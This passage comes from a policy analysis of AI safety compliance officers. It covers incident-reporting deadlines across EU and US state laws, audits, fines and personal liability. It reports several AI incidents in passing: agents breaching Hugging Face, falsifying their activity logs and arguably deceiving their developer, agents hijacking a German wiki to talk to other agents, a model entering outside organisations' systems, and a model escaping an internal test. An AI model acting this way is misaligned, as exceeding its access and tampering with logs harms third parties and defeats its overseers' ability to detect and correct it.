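The 24-hour notice goes to the police or another suitable authority, and the other state reports go to the state's own agency. The deadlines run from different points. The code counts from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California counts from when the company discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when the company concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to Pozza and colleagues. A company therefore can't gain time by postponing the meeting where it would reach that conclusion. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework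 is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, so California's rules may be stricter by 2028.

On Saturday evening nobody knows whether the hospital has permanently lost any data. The code's deadlines also apply if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so the officer should plan to file on Monday.

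The first EU report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can leave the root-cause analysis for later and record what it doesn't yet know. The Commission has published a template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). If the company files on September 11 and the incident remains unresolved, an update is due by October 9. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Resolving it includes both stopping the agent and dealing with the underlying risk.

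Illinois requires far less than the EU. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. The officer should write the EU report first and draw the state reports from it, so the accounts don't contradict one another.

Lawyers may want to delay a report because it could look like a confession. The European Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A business that builds a high-risk AI system on the company's model may also have to report, under a separate duty covered in draft guidance from the Commission (2025).

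### One event, different answers

The state laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Small changes to the facts of the hospital example can therefore change who must be notified.

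| What happened | EU code | New York and Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond its instructions, the hospital recovered in six hours, and nobody came to harm | 5 days, for the breach | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The same, but a patient died because of the disruption | 5 days for the breach, 10 for the death | 72 hours | 15 days |
| The customer ordered the attack, and a patient died | 5 days for the breach, 10 for the death | Probably no report, since nobody lost control of the model | Probably no report |
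| An unreleased model escaped from an internal test, and a patient died | Unclear | 72 hours | 15 days |

The most uncomfortable case is in the first row, where a hospital turned ambulances away, yet even the 24-hour rule may not apply because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The officer should call the French police anyway. No sensible regulator would object to an unnecessary call, and the company will be better off for having called if a patient dies on Sunday.

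The Hugging Face breach also fell outside the states' definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four categories required harm that had not occurred. The fourth, deception, required a materially greater catastrophic risk, which was hard to show, even though the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. A California official later told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an event meets such conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

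A smaller episode did lead to a report in Europe. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to communicate with other agents. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but did not say when, according to PYMNTS. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation the report was filed under, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. It adds that the EU duty applies only once a model is on the market, which is why the last row of the table is unclear. California's law didn't cover the episode, according to Mission Local.

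An officer who has to decide at short notice which laws cover an event will make some mistakes. It is safer to report whenever one of the laws might apply, and to note in each report which definition the company thinks the event meets.

### Where the process fails

**Late escalation.** The engineer who stopped the agent at 9 a.m. could have closed the ticket without telling the officer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators could examine only June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the early signs reached anyone senior. A good rule is that anyone who sees an agent enter an outside system without permission calls the officer within an hour, before working out whether it is serious. Most calls will be false alarms that take the officer a few minutes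 each.

The code warns that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they learn of an incident. If the company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and the hospital notices the intrusion after 45, nobody can reconstruct what happened. Models can also tamper with the evidence. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. The company should keep a copy of the logs that neither the model nor the team running it can change.

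**Telling the officer after the decision.** A company may invite the officer to a launch meeting only after it has briefed journalists and customers. The officer can still object, but everyone there will treat the objection as a nuisance. The company can prevent this by setting its release software to block publication of a model until the officer's dated advice is on file. The person authorised to approve the launch can still do so if the advice is unfavourable. An inspector can check for this failure by comparing the date of the advice with the date the marketing team booked the launch.

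### Staff time and cost

Neither the EU code nor the text of SB 53 includes an estimate of developers' compliance costs. The closest official figures, from a 2021 study for the European Commission, are for a different duty. The study estimated that a company making high-risk AI systems would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The hours below are assumptions for the example company, and the largest could easily be wrong by half.

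| Task | Hours in the year |
|---|---|
| Start-of-training list and EU notification | 60 |
| Six interim tests, at 20 hours each | 120 |
| Release decision and file | 300 |
| Model Report, state reports and six-month update | 800 |
| Four summaries of internal risk | 160 |
| Policy review and help for the Illinois auditor | 300 |
| Training: 80 hours to prepare, and 90 minutes each for 500 staff | 830 |
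| Twelve anonymous concerns, at 25 hours each | 300 |
| One serious incident | 500 |
| Daily monitoring of test results and internal use | 1,700 |
| Total | 5,070 |

At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about three full-time people. If each costs $400,000, the programme costs $1.2 million, or 0.06% of the company's revenue. A second model in the same year would repeat the work in the first four rows, adding about 1,280 hours, or three-quarters of a full-time person. The estimate leaves out the tests, the computing power they use, and the fees of outside testers and auditors. These may well cost more than the officer's whole team.

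The work is also spread less evenly than the average suggests. The incident takes 500 hours, perhaps 300 of them in the first week, which would occupy five people for 60 hours each. A team of three can't do that alone, so the officer needs a list of engineers and lawyers who will drop other work to help, and a deputy who can sign reports on weekends.

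## Enforcing the duty against the company and the officer

An inspector who visits the larger example company in 2029 will find a compliance officer, a safety policy and a file on the June 2028 launch. A company that only wanted to look compliant could have all three, so the inspector has to find out whether they changed what the company did.

### Following one decision through the records

The inspector should choose which decision to examine, because a company asked for an example will offer its best one. Results close to a threshold are the most useful to examine because they can give people a reason to cheat. The June result, in which the model broke into 22 of 100 practice networks, threatened a launch, while a result of 2 would not have.

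The inspector starts with a test result in the test system's log and checks when the run finished, when the officer received the result, what the officer advised and when the model was released. The inspector then starts from the company's public releases and checks that each one has a file. Some of the dates should come from records the safety team doesn't keep, such as the outside testers' invoices. If the officer's advice, the head of product's reply and the chief executive's reasons all date from the same afternoon, somebody probably wrote them afterwards for the inspector.

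One decision may not be typical. Suppose the company recorded 200 test results in a year and mishandled 10 of them. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of the mishandled results about 66% of the time, and a sample of 40 about 90%. An inspector with a week should probably read every result near a threshold and a random sample of the rest.

The inspector should interview each person alone, starting with the engineer who ran the test and ending with the chief executive. Questions can include who made the decision, what the alternatives were, and what would have happened if the officer had been on holiday. People remember the same meeting slightly differently, so identical answers are a worse sign than small contradictions. Former employees are worth calling too.

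The best evidence of the officer's influence is a decision that changed because the officer objected. In June the company gave up a full launch and sold the model only to vetted customers, which cost it money. Counting objections would not work, because a company could inflate the count by having its officer object to trivial matters. The inspector should also check whether the product team changed its plans after the warning in May.

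| What the inspector asks for | Working programme | Paper compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A year of test results | Failures and abandoned runs, with explanations | Almost nothing except passes |
| The last objection the officer lost | A signed reason from the executive who went ahead | No written trace |
| Something that changed because of the officer | A delay, a smaller launch or a repaired test | New wording in the policy |
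| The officer's use of computing power | Reruns of doubtful tests | None all year |
| What an engineer would do with a bad result | A name and a deadline | A reference to the training slides |

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay an outside auditor to do some of this work every year. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signs the report. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

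The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. An auditor without notes will struggle to compare a log from February with a decision from June.

The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that had punished an engineer for raising a concern, unless the company's own framework promised not to punish people for doing so.

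The company chooses its auditor, and the Act does not restrict it from switching auditors or require it to explain a switch. X replaced an auditor that had been critical of it after one year, and an AI company in Illinois could do the same.

The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Yet the Act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to have some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

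A frank audit could also hurt the company that paid for it. Cooley warns that a report may guide regulators and become evidence in litigation, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if lawyers supervise the preparations, the auditor may never see the most candid documents.

Finding an auditor will be difficult at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the requirements will considerably shrink the pool of auditors, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. People with the right knowledge also move between the companies and the government. Of those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the report by Singer, Bateman and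 colleagues on California's law, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the state office that receives incident reports.

Still, the audit may lead companies to appoint compliance officers even though no statute requires them. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies prepare for the question about senior personnel by formally designating a chief AI safety officer or equivalent.

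### Licensed verifiers

Some lawmakers want the government to decide who is fit to audit. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An earlier version of AB 1405, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have let the public report misconduct by a registered auditor. Neither law seems to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

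Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, have also released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper explains that the draft would have the federal government license and oversee the verifiers that large developers hire. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system is feasible.

A verifier that needs a licence risks losing it by being too lenient. Without licensing, it risks only its reputation, and leniency may even attract clients. But if the company can pick any licensed verifier, it will probably look for the most lenient one. To prevent that, the regulator would have to assign verifiers itself.

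### Internal audit and the executive's signature

Internal auditors work at the company all year, so they can watch a test while the team runs it. Their weakness is that the company employs them, and at TD Bank internal auditors checked whether controls existed but not whether anyone used them properly. An outside auditor can check the quality of their work by repeating a few of their checks. If the results match, the outside auditor can rely on the rest of their work and spend the time elsewhere.

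Requiring firms to certify their compliance each year costs even less. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also administer the RAISE Act, already does this in its cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. Every April, a firm must either certify that it materially complied the previous year or admit that it did not, identify the failures and give a timetable for fixing them. The second option makes the rule sensible, because a firm with a problem can still file a truthful statement. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign.

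An AI law could require the accountable executive to certify that the company followed its safety policy, and the compliance officer to certify that they had seen every test result and had enough staff to check them. An officer who couldn't honestly sign would be in a strong position to bargain for the missing results or staff before the certification was due.

Requiring executives to sign a certification does not guarantee that they will be held responsible if it is false. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law made the heads of listed American companies certify their accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under it. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over the company's accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

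### Evaluators inside the company

California may go further than auditing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026, and it is still only a bill. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess a model's catastrophic risks before using it internally as well as before releasing it.

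AB 1 would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's emergency services office could issue emergency orders, including to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

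Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill, though he expects fixes to some technical problems. He describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and notes that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations.

An embedded evaluator could have watched the June argument as it happened, and the company could not have replaced the evaluator for siding with the officer. Both are advantages over the Illinois audit. But people who work in a company every day may adopt its views, and they will know secrets worth billions of dollars. The evaluators would also need someone inside the company who knows where the records are and has to answer their questions. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 mentions no duty to appoint a compliance officer, but adding one looks easy.

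The state's attorney general is a sponsor of the bill, and Mowshowitz reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. The main threat to the bill may be a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which Newsweek reports would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft.

### What a fine costs the company

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making false statements about its compliance or failing to report an incident, according to the National Law Review. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois also cap fines at $1 million for a first violation but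 allow up to $3 million for each later one. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The same limit applies if a provider gives misleading answers to an information request or refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. The Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice, so the promises in a signatory's safety policy could affect the size of its fine.

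Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The table compares that with the larger example company, which earns $2 billion a year.

| Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it | Time for the $2 billion company to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, for a violation in California or a first one in New York or Illinois | Just under 8 minutes | 4.4 hours |
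| $3 million, for a later violation in New York or Illinois | 23 minutes | 13 hours |
| 3% of yearly turnover, in the EU | 11 days, if revenue stays level | 11 days |

Even the combined penalties for several violations are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. A company that broke ten promises in its framework could owe at most $10 million in California and $28 million in Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine). Anthropic would take in $28 million in under four hours. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for not filing the disclosure statement, which is about half a second of Anthropic's revenue.

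The compliance officer's team costs the $2 billion company about $1.2 million a year. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than that in each of the three states, so a company that considered only fines could save money by not employing the team.

A fine also has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $200 million a year, and its policy requires a two-week delay that would cost about $7.7 million in revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not make the delay worthwhile, even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU maximum for this company is $60 million, so the expected fine exceeds $7.7 million if the chance of paying the maximum is above about 13%. An emergency order of the kind AB 1 proposes would be a stronger deterrent. If California suspended the model, the company would lose more than $1 million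 in revenue by the end of the second day.

The EU formula uses revenue from the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would put the limit at $168 million, while a year at the 2026 rate would put it at about $2 billion. The €15 million alternative is harsh on smaller companies. For the example company with $80 million in revenue, it is roughly a fifth of annual revenue, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

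Besides fines, companies care about bad publicity, lost contracts and lawsuits from people they have harmed. But those pressures exist without the duty, and the state penalties add very little to them.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI providers took effect on August 2, 2026. They let it demand documents, get access to models and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

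In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the story. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

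Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, calls this an investigation and notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Coverage is hard to establish because OpenAI's model was not on the market. But a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine, and it may be easier to prove that an answer was misleading than that the Act covers an escaped test model. The person who drafts those answers, quite possibly the compliance officer, should keep the evidence for every sentence.

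The Commission had announced no fine under these powers by early December. In the United States, only California's law was in force in 2026, and the state does not appear to have brought a case under it. State officials had nothing to enforce after the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year, because they concluded that it fell below the reporting threshold.

### Haider, Sullivan and Brown

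The three state AI acts and Article 101 penalize the company. They don't allow fines against its compliance officer, although general laws against fraud and obstruction still apply. Three American cases from other fields suggest what personal liability might look like.

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, until 2008. Fraudsters tricked people into sending them money through MoneyGram's outlets, and some outlet owners took part. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider for failing to close outlets that the company's staff had linked to fraud and failing to make sure that the company reported suspicious activity. He argued that only the company could be liable for a bad compliance programme, but a federal judge rejected that argument in 2016.

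Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies. He admitted that he had not closed certain outlets despite strong evidence against them, and that he had organised the programme so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity generally did not see what the fraud department knew.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer. In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about an earlier breach, he learned that hackers had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC about the new breach until new management found out the following year.

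A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan argued in his defence that others at Uber knew, including Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

Timothy Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to break into American government agencies. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown for fraud, alleging that they had promoted a statement on the company's website describing good security practices while Brown and his colleagues were writing to one another about serious weaknesses. In 2024 a judge threw out most of the case but let the claim about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, so no court decided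 whether Brown had deceived anyone.

Sullivan's case is the easiest to judge because being hacked was not a crime but hiding the breach was. The equivalent at an AI company would be an officer who learns that the filters blocked 96% of dangerous requests and lets the company report 99% to the AI Office. Brown's case depended on a difference between public and private statements. An officer would take a similar risk by approving a web page that describes the filters as "rigorously tested" after writing to a colleague that the test is worthless.

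Haider concealed nothing from the public in that way, and his case should worry compliance officers most. His failure to act for years counted against him because he had specific warnings and the power to act on them. If he had lacked either, his failure would look much more like an honest one. The same would be true of an officer who had no warning because a sensible test they approved later turned out to miss a dangerous ability, or who had no power to act because the board rejected their warning.

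In 2015 the SEC's head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, described a similar standard, saying the agency generally charged compliance officers who took part in the misconduct, misled regulators or failed "wholesale" to do their jobs. The last category is vague, so an AI law that uses it should define it, and could give the example of an officer who never looks at the test results.

### Whether personal liability makes officers careful

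The case for personal penalties begins with the fact that a company's fine falls on all its shareholders, so an executive bears only a small part of it. An executive with $4 million in shares gains $200,000 if a launch raises the price by 5%. If the company is worth $40 billion, the executive owns 0.01% of it and bears only $100 of a $1 million fine. The company's fine would have to reach $2 billion to cancel the executive's gain. A personal fine could cancel it at $200,000 if the executive were sure to be caught, or at $2 million if the chance were one in ten.

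Some historical evidence suggests that managers take less risk when they have more of their own wealth at stake. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s, when managers could be personally liable for a bank's losses. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose than those who married before it. Banks run by the men with less to lose took more risk and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Few people decide when to marry based on their liability, so this comparison is more reliable than most.

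But those men ran the banks, and their nearest equivalent at an AI company is the accountable executive, who profits from a launch and can stop it. A compliance officer with a fixed salary and no launch bonus gains little from a breach, so there is much less incentive for the threat of a fine to offset.

Critics of personal liability argue that it drives away the people a company most needs. Most people don't judge a risk of ruin by its expected cost. If an officer earning $400,000 faces a 2% chance each year of a $1 million penalty, a 5% raise would cover the expected cost of $20,000 a year, but a good engineer can earn as much doing safety research with no such risk. The candidates who remain may be the ones who haven't understood the job. When India made Twitter's compliance officer personally liable, the company first filled the post with a contingent worker.

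Liability can also make an officer worse at the job. An officer who might be punished for what they knew has a reason to learn less, or to write long self-protective memos when a phone call would fix the problem. In the SolarWinds case, security chiefs warned that the SEC's approach would discourage frank internal discussion of weaknesses. They had an interest in the outcome, but they were probably right that Brown's candid internal messages had become the best evidence against him.

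Nobody seems to have measured how many good candidates refuse these jobs, or how many bad decisions the threat of a penalty prevents. On balance, the argument for liability is convincing for the executive who decides whether to launch, but for the compliance officer only where the officer lied, hid something or did no work.

### Protecting an honest officer

Making the chief executive liable instead of the compliance officer would penalize someone with the power to prevent the breach and remove the temptation to appoint an officer as a scapegoat. But the chief executive of a large company can't read every test result, and may have relied in good faith on a head of product who lied. The law should therefore hold liable whichever executive had authority over the decision, or the chief executive if the company never recorded who that was. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep their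 lists of responsible executives up to date.

Britain's reasonable-steps test for senior bankers would protect most honest compliance officers, but only once they know what counts as reasonable in such a new job. A regulator could publish a short list of steps, such as checking the log for abandoned runs, giving written advice before a release and telling the board about an unresolved breach. An officer who had taken every step on the list would have a defence unless the regulator could prove bad faith.

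**Insurance.** Companies commonly buy insurance for their directors and officers. Some policies protect only formally appointed officers, so a compliance officer should check that the policy covers them by name or job title. Even officers who win their cases can face legal costs. The case against Brown lasted two years and ended with no finding against him, and Haider's took about two and a half. Fines are different, because a fine that an insurer pays does not deter anybody. Britain's financial regulator prohibits firms from insuring anyone against its penalties, and an AI law could copy that rule while still allowing insurance for legal costs.

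**Protected reporting to the regulator.** If the chief executive had sided with the head of product in June and the board had refused to intervene, the officer could have sent the two notes to the regulator the same day. A law could provide that an officer who reports a breach within two working days of being overruled faces no penalty for that breach. This would place almost no burden on an honest officer and would give the regulator its best source of information. It would not have helped Sullivan, because he was keeping the secret himself.

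Existing laws offer only part of this protection. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against risk staff who report certain dangers or violations, while New York's act has no such rule, according to DLA Piper. California's legislature removed contractors from the protection while considering SB 53, so a small developer's outside compliance officer may not be covered. The Illinois fines do not apply to retaliation, so an employee there has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. None of these rules would protect an officer from a penalty for the breach itself if a later law introduced one.

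Protected reporting could lead officers to report everything. American financial firms, which face penalties for reporting too little, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. The problem would be manageable in AI because there are so few large developers. If ten compliance officers each sent a report every week, the regulator would receive 520 a year, which two or three people could read.
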